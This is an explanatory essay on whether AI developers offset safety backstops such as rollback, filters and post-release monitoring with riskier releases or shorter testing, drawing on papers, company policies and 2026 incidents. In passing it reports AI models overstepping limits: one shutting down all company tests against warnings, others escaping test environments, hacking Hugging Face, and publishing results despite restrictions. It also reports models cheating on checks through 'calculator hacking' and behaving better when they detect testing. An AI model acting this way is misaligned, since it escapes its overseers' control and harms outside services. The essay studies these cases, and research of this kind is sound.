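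Anthropic's account of its own conduct is better evidence of compensation. It said it had found Mythos Preview unusually reliable and well aligned, and had "accordingly" come to use it broadly, often with more powerful tools and less human supervision than earlier models. Early versions then did some damage. In one case a researcher asked the model to stop a single test, and it shut down all similar tests running at the company, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) put the overall risk from the model acting against its developers' wishes at "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company had relaxed its supervision because the model seemed to need less of it, so it was compensating for an improvement in the model itself.

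Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, called the comparison with a guide faulty because it makes software seem human and treats the danger as something adventurous clients have chosen. They preferred to compare the public with passengers on an aircraft in which AI is the engine and partly the plane. Their criticism is fair about who bears the risk, but riskier use could still offset added safety, since an airline with safer planes could fly in worse weather. Even passengers choose to board, so people living under the flight path may be a closer match for those who never use AI but could still be harmed by it.

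### The doomed climber

Mountaineering also provides the main example in a more radical argument. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagined a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but can't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a possible death. The three philosophers argued that safety measures may do the same for AI. Their argument has four premises:

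1. An AI safety failure will certainly happen at some point. By failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

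Cappelen and colleagues set out an argument which concludes that we should not make AI safer. They present it as a puzzle, since anyone who rejects the conclusion has to decide which premise is wrong. They don't extend the argument to safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not make them more dangerous over time.

Their third premise does not require risk compensation. If AI grows more powerful every year, anything that postpones the first failure makes that failure worse, even if developers behave as before. Compensation strengthens the premise, because a filter may lead a company to release powerful models sooner. Trammell's model of an AI lab has a similarly bleak result in some cases, but in his model the lab chooses how much risk to take and catastrophe is never certain.

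The philosophers consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. This is possible in principle. If the chance of a failure were 10 per cent this year and halved every year afterwards, the chance of never having one would be about 81 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment, which limits its reliability. They add that near-perfect safety needs precise control, whereas causing damage does not, and that even if safety and danger stay evenly matched on average, danger will sometimes get ahead. These are reasonable grounds for doubting that the risk will fall to zero. But reducing it to 0.1 per cent a year and keeping it there would still be worthwhile, because the average wait for a failure would then be 1,000 years.

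Another reply is to accept that the climber will fall and put a net under her. Rollback is one such net. The philosophers accept that ordinary measures to limit damage can be valuable, unless they encourage faster development of powerful AI. They doubt that such measures could cope with the worst disasters, because nobody can bring back the dead. They also admit that a measure could help the climber go higher and still make climbing safer overall. Handles fixed to the rock could do this, because she could also use them to slow her fall.

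The remaining replies are that the first failure is the wrong thing to count, which seems to be the most serious difficulty for the argument. Suppose AI becomes more powerful each year, so that a failure does 1 unit of damage in the first year, 2 in the second and so on. Suppose also that the chance of a failure each year is 50 per cent without a filter and 10 per cent with one. The first failure comes after two years on average without the filter and after ten with it, so the filter makes the first failure about five times as bad. But over ten years, the expected damage from all failures is 27.5 units without the filter and 5.5 with it.

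Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. That is true for a climber because each fall returns her to the ground. An AI failure would have the same effect only if it made people stop or go back to much weaker systems. If they carry on, the later failures still happen, so the filter is worth having. In a similar example, someone can prevent the first of three terrorist attacks but not the two larger ones. Cappelen and colleagues agree that preventing it is right. They say AI is less clear-cut, since an early disaster might prevent a later one. They add that if AI seems safe, it may attract more investment and reach a dangerous level sooner.

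The argument therefore depends largely on how people would respond to an early, smaller disaster, and that response isn't covered by any of the four premises. The argument gives developers a reason to watch which models they release because they have a filter, but it doesn't show that they should do without one.

### When layers fail together

Writing in 2004 about guards at nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding backups can fail to make a system safer, or even make it more dangerous, in three ways. A single cause can defeat several layers at once. People can do less because they expect others to do the work. The third way is risk compensation, in which those in charge use the extra protection as a reason to run the system in more dangerous conditions.

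The first problem affects the earlier calculation that safety training and a filter together let through only 1 per cent of harmful requests. A request that the model fails to recognise as harmful may be harder for the filter to recognise too, especially if one company built both from similar examples. If training still stops 90 per cent but the filter misses half of the rest, 5 per cent get through. Theft is a more extreme case, because a thief with the model's parameters can remove every safeguard.

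Shirking could occur if the team that trains a model leaves a difficult fault to the team that runs the filters, while the filter team assumes the training team has dealt with it. Anthropic's decision to put off some repairs to training was different, because the company knew about the faults and had tested its temporary solution.

Sagan illustrated the third problem with the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in unusually cold weather in 1986. A rubber ring sealed each joint in the booster rockets, with a second ring behind it in case the first failed. Sagan argued that confidence in the second ring contributed to the decision to launch. That confidence therefore helped expose the shuttle to cold that made both rings less likely to work. Both failed, and seven people died.

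An AI developer could make the same mistake with a filter that performed well on weaker models. If the developer releases a stronger model because of those results, that model may produce kinds of harmful answers that the filter has never screened. The developer can reduce this danger by retesting the filter on each new model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

### Testing with and without safeguards

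Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, proposed that companies test each model both with and without its safeguards and report both results. Testing without them shows roughly what an attacker could do after getting past the filter or stealing the model. Testing with them shows how well the released product resists misuse, although attackers may later find methods that the testers did not. The two results together have different implications for release:

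| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What Bowen and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Refuses harmful requests | Probably safe to release, even as an open-weight model |
| No dangerous ability found | Often complies | May be safe to release, but improve the safeguards before the next model |
| Dangerous ability found | Refuses harmful requests | May be safe on the developer's own computers, with restrictions and strong security |
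| Dangerous ability found | Often complies | Do not release until the safeguards are better |

If a company reported only results with safeguards, a harmless model and a dangerous one behind a good filter could look the same. In early 2025 Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely published results both with and without safeguards. Anthropic's documents for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 come much closer to what Bowen and colleagues wanted, since they report the model's hacking skills without filters and, separately, tests of how well the filters withstand attack.

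The proposal has risks. To test a model without safeguards, a developer may have to make a version that refuses nothing, which would be especially valuable to thieves. Publishing detailed results could also help attackers. Bowen and colleagues therefore suggest that companies give sensitive details to approved government bodies and publish less.

To measure the offset, a developer would need to test its previous model with the new filter, in addition to these two tests. This would show how safe the public would have been if the company had added the filter without releasing a stronger model. Anthropic has nearly done this, because much of the testing of Fable 5's filters used Opus 4.8 with very similar filters.

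It reports that an automated attacker completed 57 per cent of a set of hacking tasks using Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards, and 5 per cent using Fable 5. In a separate test without filters, Opus 4.8 produced a working attack on the Firefox browser in 8.8 per cent of trials, and the model behind Fable 5 in 88.4 per cent. These figures allow a rough illustration if we assume that the danger from each model is its percentage in the first test multiplied by its percentage in the second, and that the new filters would protect Opus 4.8 as well as they protect Fable 5.

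| Model | Attacker gets past safeguards | Working attack without filters | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, ordinary safeguards | 57% | 8.8% | 5.0% |
| Opus 4.8, new filters | 5% | 8.8% | 0.4% |
| Fable 5, new filters | 5% | 88.4% | 4.4% |

On these assumptions, the new filters would have reduced the danger by 4.6 points if Anthropic had stayed with Opus 4.8. With Fable 5, the danger falls by only 0.6 points, so the offset is about 0.87.

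The true figure could be very different because the two percentages come from different tasks, and the tasks the attacker completed were fairly simple. A serious attack takes longer and gives the filter more chances to detect it, which would make Fable 5 safer than the table implies. But skilled people might do better than an automated attacker, which would make Fable 5 more dangerous. A developer could get a more reliable estimate by running all three combinations on the same tasks.

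## Monitoring after release: replacing or adding to earlier tests

Monitoring a released AI model can reveal faults that testers missed. The developer may then test less, because it expects to catch whatever gets through, or test better, because it knows what to look for. It learns much less about the model's faults from rollback and filters, so monitoring is the backstop most likely to make it more careful.

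### What developers watch

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers monitor a released model by looking at how other companies build it into their products, how people use those products, and what harm has occurred.

Much of the monitoring is automatic, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers of it. Fast classifiers flag suspicious conversations for slower ones to re-examine, much as in Anthropic's two-stage filter. Other programs periodically search stored logs for problems that live checks can't detect, such as an attack split into many requests that each look innocent. OpenAI found a similar problem with a model built for long tasks, which could take a series of acceptable-looking steps towards a result that nobody would have approved.

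People notice many of the remaining problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people rather than automated monitors had reported 38.3 per cent of them. The share might differ for dangerous answers, since a user who wanted the answer has no reason to complain. Some reports reach the developer indirectly, through the police, journalists or public databases of AI incidents. The developer of an open-weight model relies heavily on such reports because it has no logs from the copies people have downloaded.

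Methods for monitoring AI systems after release are still immature. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American standards institute NIST, drew on three workshops and 87 papers. It found wide agreement that monitoring is necessary, but few established methods and little common terminology.

### From a flag to a response

A flag shows only that something may be wrong. A person or another program must decide whether the problem is real and how serious it is, then pass it to people who can act, for example by closing an account, adjusting a filter or withdrawing the model.

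Large numbers of flags can delay review. Suppose automated monitors raise 10,000 flags a day and staff can review 8,000. After 30 days, 60,000 flags are waiting, and if staff review them in order, it will take more than a week to reach a new one. Staff can review the most serious flags first, but only if the software has ranked them correctly. The developer could also make the monitors less sensitive, which would shorten the queue but leave more genuine incidents unflagged.

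Harm can therefore continue while a fault goes unnoticed, a flag waits for review, or the company decides what to do. In OpenAI's containment failure of September 2026, most of the delay came after someone had acknowledged the alert. The company was watching that research model closely, but a fault that slowly harms scattered members of the public could last for months before anyone connects the cases.

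Even a quick response can come too late. An OpenAI model built for long tasks once got around its restrictions and published results on a public website. The company soon closed the post, but other people had already read it and used the method in their own work. The results were harmless, but stolen personal data could spread the same way.

### The case for learning from real use

Some faults are hard to find in a laboratory. Rao and colleagues point out that a model can respond differently to the same input, and that controlled tests can't reproduce all the ways people will use it. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a model may give only safe answers in a small trial but reveal dangerous information when it handles billions of requests.

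OpenAI has long used this argument to support gradual release. It opened GPT-3, an early language model, to outside developers in 2020. About two years later, OpenAI wrote that misuse often differed from what it had feared most, and that it could not have learned this without real-world use.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, turns this into a general policy called iterative deployment. OpenAI once expected AI to advance in a sudden leap, which would have made experience with weaker models of little use. It therefore treated those models with great caution and at first withheld one of them, GPT-2. It now expects a series of smaller steps, in which it learns from each released model how to make the next one safe, and so it says that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

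In July 2026, after the problems with its long-task model, OpenAI wrote that developers must combine testing with monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

Gradual release works well for faults whose damage grows with the number of users. Suppose a fault would do 100 units of damage in a month if everyone had the model, and another month of testing has a 50 per cent chance of finding it. If the developer tests for that month and then releases the model to everyone, the expected damage in the first month is 50 units. If the developer instead gives the model to 1 per cent of users and finds the fault within a month, the damage is 1 unit.

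Releasing a model first to a small random group of users works much less well when one person can do all the damage. Suppose 100 users want to cause a disaster and any of them could do it alone with the model. A random 1 per cent of users has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. In such cases the developer needs to choose the first users for their trustworthiness, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

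Another objection is that developers who see release as a way to learn may release a model after a worrying but unclear test result, when they would otherwise have tested further. That would be risk compensation if they did so because they trusted their monitoring. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, thought the company's statement subtly favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

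### METR's case for testing earlier

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had a different reason for thinking that companies rely too much on tests just before release. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) compares such tests with crash tests for cars. Crash tests make sense because a car mainly endangers people once customers are driving it. But a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, so a test just before release comes too late to prevent the harm. Thieves may steal the model, employees may misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody intended.

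METR therefore recommended that companies test models earlier, before wide internal use at the latest, and try to forecast what future models will be able to do. It also wanted better security, monitoring of internal use and more public disclosure. OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports part of this argument, because its long-task model and the research model in September both caused trouble before any public release.

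METR said that tests before release can prevent many harms, are probably necessary, and should continue. It wanted checks to start sooner, and the monitoring it recommended takes place inside the company, so it was not arguing for replacing tests with monitoring after release.

### Harm that nobody flags

If a developer expects to detect faults after release, missing one in testing seems less serious. This is reasonable for faults that monitoring will catch, but the developer may apply the same reasoning to faults that monitoring will miss.

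In the care model, as before, the flaw survives with probability e^(−x) and does 100 units of damage. Suppose half the damage is easy to see, and monitoring prevents 90 per cent of that half. The other half is slow or scattered, and monitoring prevents none of it. The developer judges its monitoring by the harm it can see, so it assumes monitoring prevents 90 per cent of all damage and cuts its care accordingly.

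| Situation | Care | Visible harm | Unseen harm | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 4.61 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Monitoring, same care | 4.61 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Monitoring, less care | 2.30 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 |

After the developer starts taking less care, visible harm is the same as before monitoring, but total harm is 5.5 times as high. The developer therefore cannot see the problem in its records.

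Sidhu and colleagues warn that developers may be unable to detect harms that are spread thinly, and may learn of them only if the people affected complain. If a model gives slightly worse medical advice to older people, for example, each patient sees only their own answer and so has little reason to report it. With rare disasters, monitoring may flag nothing until the first one happens. Other dangerous industries deal with this partly by collecting reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system like this for AI.

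Monitoring may also overlook dangers that the developer hasn't thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on their written processes for identifying new kinds of risk. Nine scored 10 per cent or less, and the best two, Meta and Cohere, scored 50 per cent. xAI said it would watch how people used its models, but apparently only for the kinds of risk it had already listed. Companies may do more than they write down. The main argument for learning from real use is that it reveals surprises, but most of these companies had not documented how they would look for them.

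### How monitoring can improve testing

OpenAI has used records of real conversations to test new models before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) removed identifying details from people's conversations with an earlier model. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next answer. Another AI model then checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about its use of tools. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

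When the frequency of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half, the method had correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92 per cent of the time. The figure for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, was 54 per cent. Williams and colleagues also showed that the method would have revealed a new kind of cheating in GPT-5.1, called calculator hacking, before that model's release.

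The method's estimates of exact frequencies were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming each problem would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The worst error was again on calculator hacking, which the method predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers when the true figure was 35.2. Much of the error arose because the simulation didn't fully reproduce the conditions of real use, though engineers may be able to make it more realistic.

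Very rare faults remain a problem. Williams and colleagues expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 3 in 100,000 answers. A fault that affects 1 in 100,000 could escape notice, yet it would occur 1,000 times a day in a service that gives 100 million answers a day. They say tests designed to provoke rare and serious failures are still crucial. Dropping those tests because the simulation worked well on common faults would be a dangerous form of risk compensation.

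Jones and colleagues offer a partial remedy that doesn't require releasing the model. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a bad answer, then use the highest of those probabilities to forecast what will happen with many more prompts. They could predict several kinds of bad behaviour at up to 1,000 times the number of prompts tested. As such methods improve, the case for releasing a model to discover its rare faults weakens.

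Monitoring can also make people more accountable. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping records of what a model did, who approved changes and which risks the company accepted. After an accident, such records make it harder for a company to claim that nobody knew about the fault, so it may have to bear more of the cost.

In the care model, a company that bears a tenth of the damage takes 2.30 units of care, and expected harm is 10. Suppose monitoring prevents half the damage, and the records it leaves make the company liable for half of the rest. The company then raises its care to 3.22 units, and expected harm falls to 2, compared with 5 if its care had stayed the same. The offset is −0.6, which means the company's response adds to the benefit of monitoring. But a company also has a reason to keep fewer records if it expects them to be used against it.

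Rollback and filters are less likely to make developers more careful in these ways. Switching back to an old model stops the harm without explaining what caused it. A filter's log shows what it blocked, which can suggest new tests, but doesn't show the harmful requests it let through. Monitoring can find some of those requests and show which faults made a rollback necessary. Like better brakes, monitoring can make care more worthwhile, but only if the developer uses what it learns. OpenAI found that improving its long-task model's results on tests based on earlier failures led to safer behaviour in actual use.

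### Reports of shorter tests

Some evidence suggests that testing before release has become shorter. The Financial Times reported on April 11, 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests, and Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) describes a cut from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but sometimes less than a week for newer models. One current tester called the change reckless.

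According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the Financial Times got its evidence from eight people familiar with the matter. Their complaints were about resources as well as time, and they described the tests as less thorough. All three accounts rely on the same Financial Times article, so they don't confirm one another.

Five days later, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. If the company now looks for users running propaganda campaigns instead of testing each model's ability to run them, monitoring has replaced a test. But OpenAI may also have decided that the risk was less serious than others.

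The complaints continued in July 2026, when Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers had far less time to study a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, and its usage limits prevented them from running large tests. Computing costs had also risen. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said many of these problems arose because companies give outsiders access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

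Neither the Financial Times account nor the Axios account shows that better monitoring caused the shorter tests. Both mention the race to release new models, and Axios also describes practical obstacles to testing. Shorter tests just before release might not mean less testing overall. Some evaluators told Axios that outsiders should test models during training, much as METR had recommended, and a company that allowed this might need less time at the end. But the testers who spoke to Axios described losing time and gave no sign that they had gained it back earlier.

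### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act does not let companies use monitoring in place of assessment before release. For general-purpose models that could cause harm on a very large scale, Article 55 requires developers to evaluate the models, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. It separately requires them to track and report serious incidents.

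The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives more detail. Companies must show that they comply with the law, either by following the code or in another way. A company that signs the code must fully assess a model's risks before putting it on the market, and may release it only if it finds those risks acceptable. It must then monitor the model and reassess the risks if something undermines its original conclusions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the code's safety requirements go far beyond what the industry was doing.

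The code encourages gradual release. It suggests, for example, that a company can start with vetted users and widen access as monitoring provides more information. It lists gradual release as a way to reduce risk, alongside filters and safety training, but still requires the full assessment.

Two other provisions limit compensation. The more a company's case for release depends on a particular safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard, including against deliberate attacks. The company must also give its testers, including outside ones, enough time. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most tests. A company could argue that a particular test needs less, but the few days that some outside testers described to Axios would be hard to justify.

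Experience after release can still reduce some of the testing. A company need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that remain valid. It can also skip outside testing if a new model is at least as safe as a suitable older one. The new model must not raise any materially different danger or score more than negligibly higher than the older one on relevant tests of ability, so the exemption is unlikely to help with a much more capable model. There must also be no good reason to think the older model's risks are unacceptable. Monitoring could reveal such a reason, so a company that monitored the older model poorly might find it easier to qualify.

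After a serious incident, the code sets a deadline for the company's first report to the authorities:

| What the model contributed to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

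Each period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. If a model contributes to a death in January and the company finds out on June 1, the report is due by June 11. To make such delays less likely, the code tells companies to look for incidents in police reports, news stories, social media and other sources, but it sets no limit on how long they may take to find one.

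## Whether developers compensate, or other pressures explain their conduct

Some of OpenAI's testers have reported shorter tests, and Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public after withholding a model with similar hacking skills. Either change is risk compensation only if a backstop led the developer to take less care over a model, or release a riskier one, than it would have at the same time without the backstop.

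Comparing a developer with its own past can therefore mislead. Suppose a company tests one model for six weeks, adds a monitoring system, and tests the next model for four weeks. If it would have cut the tests to four weeks anyway, because a rival was about to release a model, it hasn't compensated. Now suppose it tests the next model for six weeks too, but without the monitoring it would have spent eight, because that model is more dangerous. It has compensated, even though it spent the same time testing both models.

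### Other reasons for testing less

A company may shorten its tests because each week of delay gives its competitors an advantage. It may also have found a more efficient way to test. Anthropic (2026), for example, aims to develop a largely automated method of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting flaws. If it succeeds, people could spend fewer hours on testing and still find more flaws.

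Better knowledge can have a similar effect. Anthropic once required a comprehensive assessment after three months of accumulated improvements to a model. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it extended this to six months in October 2024 because the shorter interval had led its teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. Someone who only counted assessments would conclude that Anthropic had become less careful.

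A company can also be wrong about the danger. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in *The Defender’s Window* that the company had underestimated its models' real-world hacking abilities. A developer that makes this mistake will take too little care whether or not it has a backstop. Carelessness that results from overrating the backstop, by contrast, is a particularly harmful kind of risk compensation.

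These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What happens first | Share of faults that tests find |
|---|---|---|
| Risk compensation | The developer gets a better backstop | Falls |
| Competition | A rival releases a model or is about to | Falls |
| Cheaper tests | The developer gets new testing tools | Stays the same or rises |
| Better knowledge | The developer learns which tests are useful | Stays about the same |
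| Mistaken confidence | The developer underestimates the model | Falls |

Several explanations for a developer's conduct can be true at once. A rival's release may give a company the motive to test less, while a new filter makes less testing seem acceptable. In that case the company is compensating, but it might not have done so without the rival.

One of Anthropic's rules comes close to replacing a test with a backstop. Under the October 2024 revision, a model that needed stronger safeguards had to pass intensive adversarial testing before general release. For internal use and for sufficiently trusted users, Anthropic instead required access controls and monitoring. But trusted users are less likely to misuse a model, so the lighter requirement didn't necessarily leave more risk.

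### An experiment on racing

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studies how people behave in a simplified race between AI developers. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against another participant's company.

In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and earned 1.4 more units of money, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

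A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a winner who had made six unsafe choices in nine rounds had a 40 per cent chance of losing everything.

People played no more safely with a maximum of 90 per cent than with 60, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that they would. The two groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers had also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not.

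The group with a maximum of 10 per cent made more unsafe choices than the other two, by about 0.34 and 0.32 standard deviations. (One caption in the paper states the opposite, but the test statistics and the paper's model support this direction.) That looks like risk compensation, since people with less to fear took more risks. However, the researchers added this group after seeing how the others had behaved, so its members may have differed in other ways. The difference was also no longer statistically significant in an analysis that controlled for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk.

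Even if the difference is real, it may have offset little of the protection. Suppose people facing a maximum risk of 60 per cent chose unsafe development half the time, so that winners had a 30 per cent chance of a setback. Reducing the maximum to 10 per cent would lower that chance to 5 per cent if nobody changed their behaviour. If everyone then made only unsafe choices, the chance would be 10 per cent, so the change in behaviour would offset 0.2 of the expected reduction.

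The main findings about competition came from unplanned, exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. If the opponent had just made an unsafe choice, the odds that a participant would make one next were about 2.3 times as high, enough to turn a 50 per cent chance into about 70 per cent. In another analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, participants who had just played safe had only about 1.3 times the odds of choosing unsafely after an opponent's unsafe choice, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

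The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant, and only when the researchers controlled for the participant's first-round choice. When the participant had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

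Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show whether people would have played more safely without one. No one had a backstop, and no outsiders could get hurt. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that their results are associations and don't isolate the effect of one player's move on the next. Still, people seem to respond to a competitor's unsafe choices, so a developer might cut its tests because a rival had, even with no backstop involved.

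### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Several AI companies have written such a response into their rules. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined the safety policies of 13 organisations. At least six judged a model's danger partly by comparing it with competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. This could mean that a company weakens its safeguards when a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones.

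The companies reason that strong safeguards achieve little if an attacker can use a rival's model instead. Under its own conditions, OpenAI would have to confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change, find that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully increase, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Williams and colleagues argue that total risk would stay the same only in the special case where attackers know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both models together. The argument that total risk stays the same is even weaker for accidents, because they become more common as more people use a poorly protected model. Suppose two companies have 10 million users each. One company's model gives seriously harmful health advice to one user in 100,000, and the other's to one in a million, so they harm 110 people in total.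 If the second company lowers its standard to match the first, the total rises to 200.

Companies may also overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors', which they can't easily inspect. And small increases in risk can add up, although each might seem harmless. If companies took turns accepting a 5 per cent increase, total risk would nearly double after 14 decisions.

A company that takes less care because someone else has made the world more dangerous isn't engaging in risk compensation, because nothing has improved its protection. A driver who compensates would respond to greater danger by slowing down. The trigger could help researchers tell the two apart, since compensation should follow improvements in a company's own backstops, while competitive weakening should follow a rival's release.

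### Anthropic's revised policy

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's policy once committed the company to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of danger. In February 2026 the company replaced this commitment with a distinction between what it would do by itself and what it thought the whole industry should do.

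Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported.

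Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in developing such a model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors have contained the risk, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to cut corners may be greatest.

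Anthropic gave other reasons. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Government action had also been slow, and one company might not be able to achieve some of the old policy's protections alone.

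This makes risk compensation an unlikely explanation for the revision. A compensating company relaxes because its protection has improved, but Anthropic gave up its promise partly because it doubted it could build the protection future models would need. It also added some duties, such as publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it relies heavily on a comparison with competitors to justify going ahead, its board and a separate oversight body must now approve the report.

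A company's own explanation isn't conclusive, because the company may prefer to blame competitors rather than admit that it wants to move faster. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, blamed the companies themselves for the race. He thought it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

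Competition can also encourage care. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's good practices. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them. Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one, but they might have written such policies anyway, as governments and the public became more worried about AI.

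### Whether there is restraint to relax

In Trammell's 2024 model of an AI lab, safety work can backfire if fear of a catastrophe is making the lab hold back. One critic objected that labs weren't holding back much. If labs are already going as fast as they can, better protection reduces the risk without making them go faster.

Trammell agreed but thought there was a good chance this would change. A future system might bring enormous benefits if it worked and disaster if it didn't. Fear of disaster might then lead a lab to release far less than it otherwise would, and better protection could persuade it to release much more. Trammell compared this with heroin, which kills fewer people than alcohol because its danger puts most people off. If heroin became as safe as alcohol, so many more people might use it that it would eventually cause more deaths than alcohol does now.

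The critic accepted that this could happen but thought the main danger would then be disagreement about risk, because the least worried developer would go first. Much safety research, such as tests that reveal danger, helps developers agree on how dangerous a system is, and so could make such a world safer. A filter, by contrast, makes a given model safer to release. Trammell said he would be glad if most safety work turned out to be more like the tests.

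The objection was stronger in 2024 than it is now. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, and later paused the general release of new advanced models until its filters improve. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra. These companies now show some restraint that they could relax, at least with their most dangerous models, so a better backstop can have more effect on what they release.

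### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI began to slow down after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune (2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused parts of its training for two weeks, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by rewarding successful behaviour, were still on hold. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the company had also stopped research jobs in which its advanced models could run code or use tools to reach the internet, and was reviewing each one before restarting it.

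OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the company's stricter standards to the incident and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its own rules required. A second pause followed the containment failure in September.

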